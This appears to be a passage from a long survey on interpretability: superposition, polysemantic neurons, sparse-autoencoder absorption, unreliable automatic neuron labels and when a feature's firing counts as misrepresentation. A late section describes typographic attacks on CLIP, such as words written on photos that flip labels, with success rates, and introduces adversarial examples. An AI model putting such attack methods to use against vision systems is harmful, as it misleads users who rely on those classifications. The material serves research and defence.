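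The survey therefore defines superposition by two conditions: the directions overlap, and a specified kind of reading method recovers each concept to a specified accuracy. In larger layers, a single linear map that can recover any combination of active concepts needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of the number of concepts active at once. Methods that search for the shortest list of concepts that could explain the state can succeed with a number of dimensions that grows roughly in proportion to the number of active concepts. So in these layers too, one method can read a state correctly when another misreads it.

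The toy networks also tended to put concepts that never occurred together in opposite directions, where one lowers the reading of the other. They tended to put concepts that always occurred together in perpendicular directions or, if there wasn't room, side by side. With still less room, they merged the two concepts into one direction for their average. A direction formed this way from "horse" and "saddle" might fire on a saddle in a shop window. It would be hard to call that interference, because the network would have no separate horse direction for the saddle to disturb.

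Elhage and colleagues warned that it was unclear which of these results would carry over to real networks, and thought some of the geometry was probably specific to their models.

### Interference depends on which concepts occur together

More recent work measures how often overlaps come into play. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two latents of a sparse autoencoder as

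I = ρ π M.

Here ρ is the overlap between their directions, π is the share of inputs on which both are active, and M is the average product of their activations on those inputs. Suppose "horse" and "lorry" overlap by 0.5 but are both active in only one picture in 1,000, while "horse" and "saddle" overlap by 0.1 and are both active in one picture in 50. If M is 1 for both pairs, the effective interference is 0.0005 for "horse" and "lorry" and 0.002 for "horse" and "saddle", so "saddle" interferes with "horse" four times as much as "lorry" does, despite its smaller overlap.

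Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160M. The most constrained ones reduced overlap specifically between latents that were active together. Autoencoders with a bias, an adjustable scale or separate directions for reading and writing could keep more of the overlap between latents that reinforced each other.

In the pentagon, if the neuron reads horses along a separate direction perpendicular to the lorry direction, a lorry adds nothing to the reading and a horse still gives 0.95. But the interference from a ladder rises from 0.31 to 0.59. In a crowded layer, removing one source of error can make another worse, and the better reading direction depends on whether lorries or ladders are more common.

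Effective interference can't by itself identify false firings. If a picture of a lorry wrongly activates the horse latent, it counts as a picture on which the horse and lorry latents are both active, just as a picture of a horse and a lorry does. Costa and Tolooshams also caution that the sign of the value doesn't show whether the interaction helps or harms the network. Some overlaps may be informative. Costa and Tolooshams cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so that nearby days have similar directions. If "horse" and "donkey" overlap because the animals are alike, a weak response to a donkey may be part of what the horse direction represents, and removing it could lose information.

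### A neuron for cat faces and car fronts

The image classifier InceptionV1 contains a neuron, labelled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) considered whether these share some subtle property. They generated images to activate the neuron as strongly as possible and found whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no shared property. Leaving the legs aside, there are three accounts of what the neuron represents.

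On one account, the cat-and-car neuron has a single disjunctive content, "cat face or car front". Firing on either is correct, and firing on a bread bin is an error. The same network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads through separate pathways, and later neurons respond to both, a pattern that Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases". But both cases are dog heads, so it is obviously useful for the network to treat them alike. For the cat-and-car neuron, the best evidence of a disjunctive content would be a later neuron that uses its activation alone, for some purpose that suits cats and cars equally. A network that drives a vehicle, for example, might brake for either. It is harder to think of such a purpose in a classifier that has to give them different labels.

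On another account, the neuron has two contents, and the other active neurons determine which one applies, as context does for the word "bank". *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are active, their combined input can push a later car neuron past its threshold, while neurons for ears or dumbbells get too little input to fire. If this account is right, activating the cat-and-car neuron should favour "cat" when fur is also present and "car" when wheels are, and should do little by itself. Errors would still be possible, since furry seat covers behind a windscreen might select the wrong content and lead later layers to detect a cat.

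The disjunctive account can explain most of this too. If one neuron means "cat or car" and other neurons rule out a car, together they indicate a cat. But if later neurons only use the activation in combination with others, "cat or car" doesn't describe anything the network responds to, and it seems better to say that the neuron has two contents, "cat" and "car".

On the remaining account, the neuron has no content of its own, because the vehicle is a direction that runs across many neurons. The neuron is like the letter "c", which appears in both "cat" and "car" but doesn't mean either. Olah and colleagues found something close to this in InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron that detects cars and apparently nothing else. The next layer spreads that information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and later layers can still recover it as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.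 In the layer with the dog neurons, the vehicle that represents cars is presumably the whole pattern of activity across those neurons.

Changing the pattern and the neuron separately could provide evidence for this account. If a cat direction of length 1 is spread equally over 25 neurons, its component along each neuron is 0.2. Switching off one neuron lowers the cat reading from 1 to 0.96, so the output should barely change, whereas removing the whole direction should remove the representation of a cat. The firing of one neuron would then be neither right nor wrong, but the layer could still misrepresent a car as a cat if its state extended too far in the cat direction. If the direction is spread over fewer neurons, each one matters more, and this account becomes more like the one on which context determines what a neuron's firing represents.

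Studying what makes the neuron fire won't settle whether it represents several concepts or one. *PURE* (2024) separates a polysemantic neuron into purer features by identifying the circuits that drive it in different cases. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters a language-model neuron's activations by meaning and revises each cluster's description against the neuron's actual responses. The resulting descriptions predict the neuron's activations better than a single description written in one pass. These methods can show that the cat and the car activate the neuron through different circuits or fall into different clusters. But the same is true of dog heads facing left and right, and the neuron that pools them may well have one content.

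Elhage and colleagues suggest another test, which asks what a larger network would do. They regard "cat" and "car" as features and "cat plus car" as a mixture. Their working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. (They use "feature" for the property represented, not for the neuron or direction that represents it.) If larger versions of InceptionV1 had separate neurons for cats and cars, the original's shared neuron would look like a way of saving space, which counts against giving it the disjunctive content "cat or car". They admit that the definition is slightly circular. The test also uses one network as evidence about another, which might use its neurons differently.

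### The lorry fronts

The horse feature is already a direction, so the account on which the neuron is the wrong vehicle needs adjusting. On the adjusted account, the researcher's direction is slightly wrong because it mixes the network's own horse and lorry directions. The other two accounts apply as before. Interference adds the possibility that the direction represents only horses.

The researcher can tell these possibilities apart by raising the direction's activation in pictures that contain neither a horse nor a lorry and seeing which labels become more likely.

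| Picture | One disjunctive content | Two contents | Horse only, with interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | "horse" and "lorry" | neither | "horse" |
| Wheels and headlamps | mostly "lorry" | "lorry" | "horse" |
| Hooves behind a fence | mostly "horse" | "horse" | "horse" |

The empty road distinguishes the first two accounts from each other, and the wheels and headlamps distinguish both from interference. If the researcher's direction is a mixture, raising it should make both labels more likely on the empty road, just as it would if the direction had a disjunctive content. She could then look for two nearby directions that each affect one label. If she finds them, and the original direction has no effect when she holds both fixed, the network has separate horse and lorry directions.

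In the pentagon, one neighbour isn't enough to make the horse neuron fire, so if interference is the cause, the 20 lorries that made the direction fire should tend to share their pictures with something else that overlaps with it. Suppose 24 of the 100 lorries have ladders on their roofs, and 18 of the 20 firings come from those 24. The researcher subtracts the ladder direction's contribution from the layer's state, and 17 of the 18 firings stop. Interference then explains most of the 20 firings, and those are errors. Erasing the ladders from the photographs would give weaker evidence, because it also changes the shapes in the picture.

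Interference is less plausible if the firings have no connection with ladders or anything else in the scene. Another reason for caution is that the toy networks tended to put features that rarely occur together in opposite directions. Horses and lorries rarely share a photograph, so if they were arranged this way, a lorry would make the horse direction less likely to fire.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

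A neuron can respond to unrelated things even when no directions overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that this can happen just because perpendicular directions are rotated out of line with the neurons. For example, if two neurons can have negative activations, a cat might set them to 0.71 and 0.71, and a car to 0.71 and −0.71. The first neuron responds equally to both. Because the two directions are perpendicular, adding the activations still recovers the cat exactly, and subtracting the second from the first recovers the car. The layer therefore makes no mistake when its first neuron responds to a car.

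*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treated superposition as only one form of polysemanticity. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* uses theory and experiments to show that concepts can also come to share a neuron by accident, even in a network with enough neurons for every concept. The random initial weights sometimes favour the same neuron for two concepts, and training then strengthens the overlap. Suppose the initial weights favour one of 1,000 neurons, chosen at random, for each of 200 concepts. There are 19,900 pairs of concepts, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same neuron, so about 20 pairs will start out sharing one.

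Accidental sharing weakens the test based on a larger network. With 10,000 neurons, the expected number of shared pairs falls to about two, so most would separate, but a pair that remained together might have done so by chance. The accident also needn't affect what the neuron represents. If firing on cats reduced the loss and firing on cars did too, a theory based on training can assign it both contents, whatever first brought them together. (This assumes that training can give a single neuron a function.)

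A neuron in a language model that seems to represent several concepts may represent a single word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of superposition fail to separate the two, because the inputs that activate a neuron for seemingly different concepts may share a word form. For example, a neuron that fires on "bank" in passages about rivers and about loans might combine two concepts, or it might detect the word. A researcher could also test the neuron on "lender" and "shore". If it fires on neither, it probably represents the word "bank", and its firing is correct in both kinds of passage. Firing on all three words would make two concepts more likely.

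The apparent mixture may also be one concept that the researcher doesn't recognise at first. For example, Mu and Andreas found that a neuron labelled "cradle or autobus or fire escape" responded to vertical rails.

### What makes a feature monosemantic

Researchers call a unit monosemantic if it has a single meaning, and many want to replace polysemantic neurons with units of this kind. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the goal is underspecified, because researchers use five different criteria:

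1. The unit fires on a coherent set of inputs.
2. It reliably detects a particular concept.
3. A short description in ordinary language covers its behaviour.
4. It plays a single causal role in the network's computation.
5. It can't be split into smaller components.

A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The paper argues that the criteria serve three purposes. Some provide evidence that a unit is monosemantic without proving it, and some describe properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. Only two, which are versions of the fourth and fifth, are constitutive, meaning that they define what it is for a unit to be monosemantic. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the network's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

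Suppose a network runs the toll bridge where horses and lorries pay extra. One unit fires on either, and its only effect is to add the surcharge. Its inputs aren't visually coherent, so it fails the first criterion. But it corresponds to one variable, whether to charge extra, and splitting it into a horse part and a lorry part wouldn't better explain how the network sets the toll, so it is monosemantic by the two constitutive criteria. A unit with disjunctive content can therefore be monosemantic.

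The cat-and-car neuron probably fails, because later layers have to treat cats and cars differently. Separating the two would improve almost any explanation of how the network labels pictures.

Most tests examine a unit's responses, so their evidence is inconclusive. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which one system proposes an explanation of a unit and another uses it to rank new inputs as low, medium or high activation. The explanation's score is how much it improves on guessing. If only a fully correct order counts, guessing succeeds one time in six, so an explanation that succeeds 70% of the time improves on it by about 53 percentage points. But "fires on horses and lorry fronts" could score well whether the unit had one content or two, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* acknowledges that a good score isn't enough to prove monosemanticity.

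Stability is another source of evidence. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between the stability of units and their monosemanticity across 40 combinations of dataset, model and sparse autoencoder. It also notes that a structurally well-defined unit may reflect distinctions that don't match human categories, so a stable unit can still be hard to name.

The phrase "at the chosen level of detail" leaves some of the decision to the researcher. Splitting a dog-head unit into left-facing and right-facing parts helps explain how the network handles poses, but adds little to an explanation of how it recognises dogs. The same unit could therefore be monosemantic for one project and not for another, which resembles Egan's view of content.

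A monosemantic unit can still misfire. In the pentagon, the horse neuron can correspond to a single variable that later layers use in a single way, and still fire on a lorry with a ladder. The two constitutive criteria also don't determine whether the neuron's content is "horse" or "horse-like outline", since either could be the single variable. A researcher who has shown that the horse direction is monosemantic can rule out a separate lorry content, but she still has to find out what its one content is before she can count its errors.

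## When the researcher's label or dictionary is at fault

Researchers usually work out a feature's content using a label and the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), both of which they create. A person or a language model writes the label after looking at a sample of whatever activates the feature. If either the label or the dictionary is faulty, the feature may fire or stay inactive when researchers don't expect it to, even though the model has made no mistake.

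### One neuron with three apparent meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in BERT whose meaning seemed to depend on where the sentences came from. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, briefcase or coat.

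A researcher who had seen only the Quora questions might have named the neuron "questions about songs". She would have counted its response to a sentence about the Battle of Britain as an error, or as evidence that the neuron had a second content.

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a neuron's top examples or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in 14% of the randomly drawn sets. They also found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions, so a clear pattern among the top examples is poor evidence that a neuron is special. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

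This is partly because each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours, and share something that need not be what the direction represents. Similarly, people speak Portuguese in the ten northernmost towns of Portugal and Greek in the ten northernmost towns of Greece, but "north" doesn't mean either language. Some annotators were also much more inclined than others to see patterns.

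The illusion doesn't affect everything. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed this trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

### Labels written by a language model

In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the explanations that had scored best on the method's own measure. Of the words and phrases that fell under an explanation, 64% activated the neuron. Of those that activated the neuron, only 50% fell under the explanation. (Huang and colleagues call these figures precision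 and recall because they are scoring the explanation. For a neuron scored as a detector, the two names would be the other way round.)

A neuron labeled "days of the week" activated for a sentence about Wednesday but not for one about Thursday. It also activated for a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. If the label is right, the neuron missed a weekday and misrepresented something else as one. Since even the best explanations have error rates like these, it is safer to suspect the label first.

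The explanations had scored well because of how Bills and colleagues tested them. Each test used ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts contains it, so the half-wrong label will nearly always get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues avoided this by generating examples from the label.

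They also swapped activations between prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and "The year after 2000 is". On most tasks, swapping the neurons that GPT-4's labels picked out had about as much effect as swapping random ones. Swapping neurons whose activations most closely followed the relevant words had a much larger effect, though this took hundreds of neurons at a time. The layer contained usable information about the concepts, but the labels were a poor guide to which neurons carried it.

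A label can also be vague when the feature isn't. More than 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Mozzarella is a borderline case of that description. If the neuron responds to mozzarella exactly as it does to pizza, or not at all, only the wording is vague.

These results concern single neurons in an old model, whereas researchers now mostly label SAE latents and use better language models to do it. Some methods, such as NeuronScope, also revise a description after checking it against actual activations. But automatic descriptions can still mislead. In preliminary experiments reported in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write new texts that would activate a latent. When they added the latent's description to its real examples, the new texts were less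 likely to activate it, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested automatic labels for the latents of SAEs trained on three vision models. They cut each picture into 16 squares and used one model to caption each square. A language model then used the captions to propose a concept for each latent and predict how strongly the latent would respond to squares from other pictures. The label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

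The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and image collection. For one combination, shuffling the captions reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero, so the labels did capture something. All the SAEs reproduced at least 89% of the variation in the activations, which shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its latents are hard to label.

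A low score doesn't show which part of the process failed. The language model worked from captions, not the pictures, and a caption such as "brown, rough texture" may leave out whatever the latent detects. Chiaburu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the automatic scores and those of human volunteers, but they used only 14 images and two latents. Their test also used five strongly activating pictures and five random ones, so it could easily miss the kind of rare exception Huang and colleagues described.

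### How a dictionary splits a concept

A careful label can't fix a dictionary that has divided the activations badly. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a case of feature splitting in an SAE where one latent fired on words beginning with a lower-case "l" and another on those beginning with a capital "L".

Someone who found only the lower-case latent might name it "begins with L" and record a miss when it doesn't activate on "LIFT". The two latents together cover the concept, so splitting does little harm once a researcher has found all the pieces. Chanin and colleagues look for the pieces by training a classifier on one latent, then on two, and so on. If adding a latent makes the classifier clearly better, the concept has probably split.

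### Why the "S" latent is silent on "short"

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The latent fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word. The same SAE had a separate latent for "short".

The latent fails to fire because of how researchers train SAEs. Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing the model's activations accurately and penalises it for using many latents or strong activations. For example, the model's state for "short" might be the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for "begins with S" and one for the word itself.

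1. The SAE could fire both latents at strength 1. This rebuilds the state exactly, with a total activation of 2.
2. It could instead turn the "short" latent to point midway between the two directions and fire it alone at strength 1.41. This also rebuilds the state exactly, and costs less.
3. "Short" always begins with S, so the "short" latent can carry the S direction every time without introducing an error.
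4. Training therefore moves the S direction into the "short" latent and turns the "begins with S" latent off for that word.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They gave an SAE four features in perpendicular directions, and it recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only together with a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature no longer fired when the latent for the specific feature fired.

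In Gemma, the direction of the "short" latent contained only about a fifth as much of the S direction as the main latent's did. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off impaired the model's ability to name the word's first letter more than switching off any other latent did. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the S direction from this latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

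The model's state contained the information that "short" begins with S, and later layers used it. The latent's failure to fire is a fact about the SAE, which isn't part of the model. On a theory based on training, it isn't even a malfunction of the SAE, which was trained partly to fire fewer latents. The error is to assume that the latent's activation captures everything the model represents about the letter S.

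Absorption can also look like vagueness. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, uses the term "partial absorption" for cases where the general latent still fires weakly and other latents supply the rest. If the horse direction came from an SAE, its half-strength response to mules could arise this way. Suppose the model's state for a mule extends a full unit in the horse direction, with the horse latent supplying 0.5 and a separate mule latent supplying the other 0.5. The model would then be representing the mule fully as a horse. To check for this, a researcher can add up what all the active latents contribute in the horse direction. A total of 0.5 would mean that the half strength comes from the model.

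Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had released. They found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs, and they think their count is probably too low because it leaves out partial absorption.

### Silence on similar texts

Tian and colleagues measured how often latents fail to activate on texts similar to ones that activate them. For each latent, they collected 15 texts that activated it and had a language model write ten similar ones. They call the share of new texts that activate the latent its sensitivity. In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, they examined 1,347 that had scored as highly interpretable on automatic tests. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

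The new texts weren't to blame for the failures. Human judges who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave 83% of the real examples the same rating. But texts that people can't tell apart may still differ in a way that affects the model's activations, so the failures may not all be faults in the SAE.

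Only about 6% of the well-labelled latents had poor sensitivity, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded 79% of the latents they sampled from this dictionary, because these were too rare or needed a longer passage to activate. Average sensitivity also fell with dictionary size, from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those of a million. Absorption would help explain this, since a larger dictionary has more specific latents that can activate in place of general ones.

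### Different dictionaries for the same activations

The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random numbers from which training starts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares training runs that differ only in those numbers. For an SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. If SAEs simply found the features a model uses, the runs should have given much the same list. So the horse latent that puzzles a researcher in one run may have no counterpart in the next.

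Even a single dictionary can allow several descriptions of one state. Suppose it contains the directions "horse", "cart" and "horse-drawn cart", and the last happens to equal the cart direction plus half the horse direction. A picture of a horse and cart puts the model in the state horse + cart. The SAE can describe this state in two ways:

horse + cart = ½ horse + horse-drawn cart.

Both descriptions are exact and use two latents. In one description, the horse latent fires at full strength. In the other, it fires at half strength, and a researcher might conclude that the animal is a borderline horse or that the model is uncertain.

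An SAE gives only one answer because it has a fixed procedure for computing activations. A different procedure could give the other answer with the same dictionary, and counting active latents doesn't favor either. A penalty on total activation would usually break the tie, as would choosing the description that takes the fewest bits when common activation strengths have short codes. These rules are reasonable, but each adds an assumption of the researcher's that may not match how the model represents information.

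### Latents that fit a label by chance

A researcher might test 32,000 latents for a link with a concept and accept any result that chance would produce one time in 100. If none of the latents has a real link, she should expect about 320 false discoveries. She might then name one of these latents "negative reviews" and count its later response to a cheerful review as a mistake.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied a statistical method for limiting such discoveries. It gives each latent an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the concept. A latent passes only if it beats its copy by a sufficient margin. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of an SAE for the small language model Pythia-70M on 4,096 film reviews, to find which ones carried information about whether a review was positive.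 With the method set to allow 10% false discoveries on average, 129 latents passed.

Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, which overstates the result. The test covered only sentiment, so a latent that perfectly detected the past tense would probably have failed it. The guarantee also holds only if a bell-shaped distribution describes the latents well enough, which is doubtful for activations that are often zero. The method is more useful for checking a proposed label than for deciding which latents are real.

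### Prediction and control with imperfect latents

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of these findings and reply that latents needn't be perfect to be useful. Paulo and Belrose themselves call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. The "begins with S" latent didn't activate on "short", but it still scored 0.81 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

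*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the reply. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear when the SAE was retrained. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and to predict. Most of the unstable ones had little effect individually and responded to rare details of how words are written. As a group, though, they reflected a small region of the activation space that reappeared in every run but that each SAE divided differently. Researchers may therefore get a steadier answer by using the whole group than by relying on a single latent.

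This supports the use of SAEs for prediction, but it doesn't show that a particular latent is reliable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. A good average can also hide a consistent failure. If "short" makes up one in 200 of the S words in a test, a latent that always misses it loses only half a percentage point of recall. That hardly matters for sorting words, but it could matter a great deal if the latent is supposed to detect deception and always misses one kind of it.

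Controlling a model through its latents has similar limits. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment showed that turning a latent up can change what a model writes. But setting the "begins with S" latent to zero, to try to remove the model's knowledge of that letter, changes nothing on "short", where the latent was already zero. Successful control also doesn't settle whether a direction represents horses or horse-like outlines.

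### Checking the label, the dictionary and the model

The easiest way to check a label is to test the feature on data from another source. If a researcher named a latent "horse" using photographs from riding schools, she could try pictures of wild horses and of dogs behind fences. If the latent fires on the dogs but not on the wild horses, "animal behind a fence" is a better name, and the supposed errors no longer count as errors. She should choose some pictures because they fit the label and others because the latent fires on them, since either set alone can miss half the problem. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* recommends using several datasets for the same reason. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took each set of a neuron's top examples from at least two parts of a large text collection, but acknowledged that the illusion could still occur.

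If the label holds up, the researcher can retrain the SAE from several random starts. A surprising response that appears in only one run probably comes from the dictionary. But if other runs have no matching latent, that is only weak evidence about the model, because many latents fail to reappear anyway. Retraining also won't remove absorption, because the penalty that causes it is the same in every run. To check for absorption, she should also vary the dictionary's size. If a smaller dictionary has no latent for "short" and its "begins with S" latent fires on that word, the larger dictionary caused the latent's earlier failure to fire.

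A supervised probe works directly on the model's activations, so it bypasses the dictionary. The researcher compares the probe with the latent on the disputed cases. Chanin and colleagues found absorption this way, by looking for words that a probe classified correctly but that did not activate the latent. For the horse latent, she should leave the disputed kinds of picture out of the probe's training data, or the probe may learn them as special cases.

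| Surprising response | Probe gives the same answer | Probe gives a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Latent is silent on ponies | The model may not represent ponies as horses | Another latent may carry the horse direction, or the label is too broad |
| Latent fires on cows at dusk | The model's state for the cow resembles its state for a horse | The latent or its label is probably at fault |

Suppose the latent fires on 5 of 50 ponies, while the probe classifies 47 of the 50 as horses. The model evidently has the information, and the researcher can look for a pony latent that carries it. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for this, she should remove the horse direction from the pony latent's contribution and see whether the output changes, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short".

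Agreement between the probe and the latent can also be misleading. If the probe classifies 28 of the 30 dusk cows as horses, the dictionary probably isn't at fault. But a probe trained only on daylight pictures may have learned to detect a horse-like outline, and then its agreement with the latent doesn't show that the model misrepresents the cows as horses.

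## When a wrong activation explains a wrong output

After checking the feature's label and the dictionary, a researcher may still want to know whether the feature's firing explains the network's wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that compares faces, with an internal variable that records whether two faces show the same expression. On some inputs the variable takes the value for "same" when the expressions differ, and the network then outputs the wrong label. They find it natural to say the network misrepresents the two faces, and more cautiously suggest that this misrepresentation helps explain the wrong label.

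When a network gets an input wrong, a feature can fire oddly on that input without causing the mistake. A feature can also contribute to a wrong answer while representing the input correctly.

### Five conditions

The conditions below combine Harding's criteria and interchange interventions with checks for whether a feature has a second content or a faulty label. None of the researchers who developed these tests proposed the full list.

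1. Content: evidence that doesn't include the disputed cases supports a particular content for the feature.
2. Mismatch: the feature fires on a case outside the extension of that content.
3. Use: later layers treat the case as they treat cases inside the extension.
4. Correction: suppressing the firing corrects the output.
5. Rivals: the researcher has ruled out a second content and a wrong label.

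A researcher might first use the training data and a set of daylight photographs to establish that the horse direction represents horses. She then finds 30 new pictures of cows at dusk on which the direction fires. The classifier labels 24 of them "horse", and its later layers represent a mane. When she lowers activation along the direction to its usual level for daylight cows, 20 of the 24 labels change to "cow". Changes of the same size along random directions correct only one label. If she also finds from the training data that firing on dusk cows raised the loss, "horse-like outline" becomes a poor alternative interpretation of the direction. She then has good evidence that misrepresentation caused about 20 of the wrong labels, though the other four need another explanation.

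These conditions are for showing that a misrepresentation explains a particular mistake. A firing can fail to meet them and still be a misrepresentation, as when the riding classifier gives the right answer for a cow alone in a field.

Philosophers of science call a test severe when a false claim would probably fail it. Suppressing a feature is not a severe test of whether its wrong activation explains a wrong output if suppression would have changed the output in the same way after a correct activation. The programme of the University of Copenhagen's *Workshop on Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, dated November 2026, includes a talk by Alessandro Corona Mendozza of Aarhus on severe testing for representational claims. The workshop's call for abstracts includes a question about the role of misrepresentation in explanations of AI models.

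### The apple labelled "iPod"

The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reported that in 2021, researchers at OpenAI put a handwritten "iPod" note on an apple, and the vision system CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP has one part that processes images and another that processes text. To classify a picture, a user writes a short text for each possible label, and CLIP picks the label whose text best matches the picture.

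In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the image-processing part of CLIP that respond to one theme in several forms. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a "Spider-Man" neuron responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character. A "finance" neuron responds to piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs. Adding dollar signs to a picture of a poodle activates this neuron, and CLIP then classifies the dog as a piggy bank.

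To measure how often such attacks succeed, Goh and colleagues wrote a word or symbol in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 photographs. They counted an attack as a success if it changed the most likely label to the target label.

| Text added | Target label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

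The text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels. Without it, the system classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

The outputs are wrong, but the neurons may not be. The word "trash" really is written on the picture, so if a neuron represents a theme that a picture can show or spell out, its firing on the word is a correct broad application. The evidence favours this kind of content, since the neurons respond to drawings, photographs and words in ordinary, unaltered pictures. Calling the firing an error would mean saying that the finance neuron represents only the presence of a piggy bank, which would make its regular responses to dollar signs mistakes too.

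A simple classifier can turn correct firings into a wrong answer. Goh and colleagues built one that used only three neurons per label on average. Suppose such a classifier scores "piggy bank" as twice the finance neuron's activation and "poodle" as twice a dog neuron's activation. In a picture of a poodle with dollar signs, the poodle activates the dog neuron at 1.0 and the dollar signs activate the finance neuron at 1.5, so "piggy bank" wins by 3 to 2. Both neurons respond correctly to the picture, but the classifier mistakenly treats the finance neuron, which responds to anything financial, as a detector of piggy banks. This works on most photographs because few pictures of poodles include dollar signs.

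Suppressing the finance neuron would presumably restore "poodle", so the case could meet the correction condition even though the neuron is right. It fails the mismatch condition because the neuron's best-supported content applies to the picture. For the apple, the reported evidence is the changed label, which doesn't identify a neuron to assess.

Two further observations fit this reading. Goh and colleagues compare the attacks with the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and less accurate at naming a colour when the word spells a different one. When they gave CLIP the same task, its error rate was very high. A person who says "green" when shown the word "green" in red ink has usually seen the red clearly, but the word has interfered with the response. CLIP users also soon reported that better-chosen labels made such mistakes much rarer, which suggests that the image part still carried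 information about the apple and that the choice of labels had hidden it.

Some of CLIP's neurons may represent separate things instead of one broad category. Goh and colleagues describe a neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another for actors and velociraptors. They call such neurons "conjoined" because the concepts overlap superficially in one form, such as spelling, and then extend to unrelated things. The overlap may date from early training, when the network couldn't yet tell the words apart, though Goh and colleagues haven't ruled out coincidence. If a picture of someone called Philip activates the neuron and leads to the label "Philippines", a researcher should check whether the neuron represents both the name and the country before calling the activation an error.

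### Adversarial pictures that teach a classifier

Typographic attacks are easy to see. A standard adversarial example is a picture changed too slightly for people to notice, yet a classifier mislabels it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers often make these mistakes by responding to real patterns that people can't see. Many researchers had treated the mistakes as flukes.

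By "feature" they mean any function f that assigns a number to an input x. Let y be +1 if the picture shows a cat and −1 if it doesn't. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if this average stays above zero after an adversary has made the worst small change allowed to every picture:

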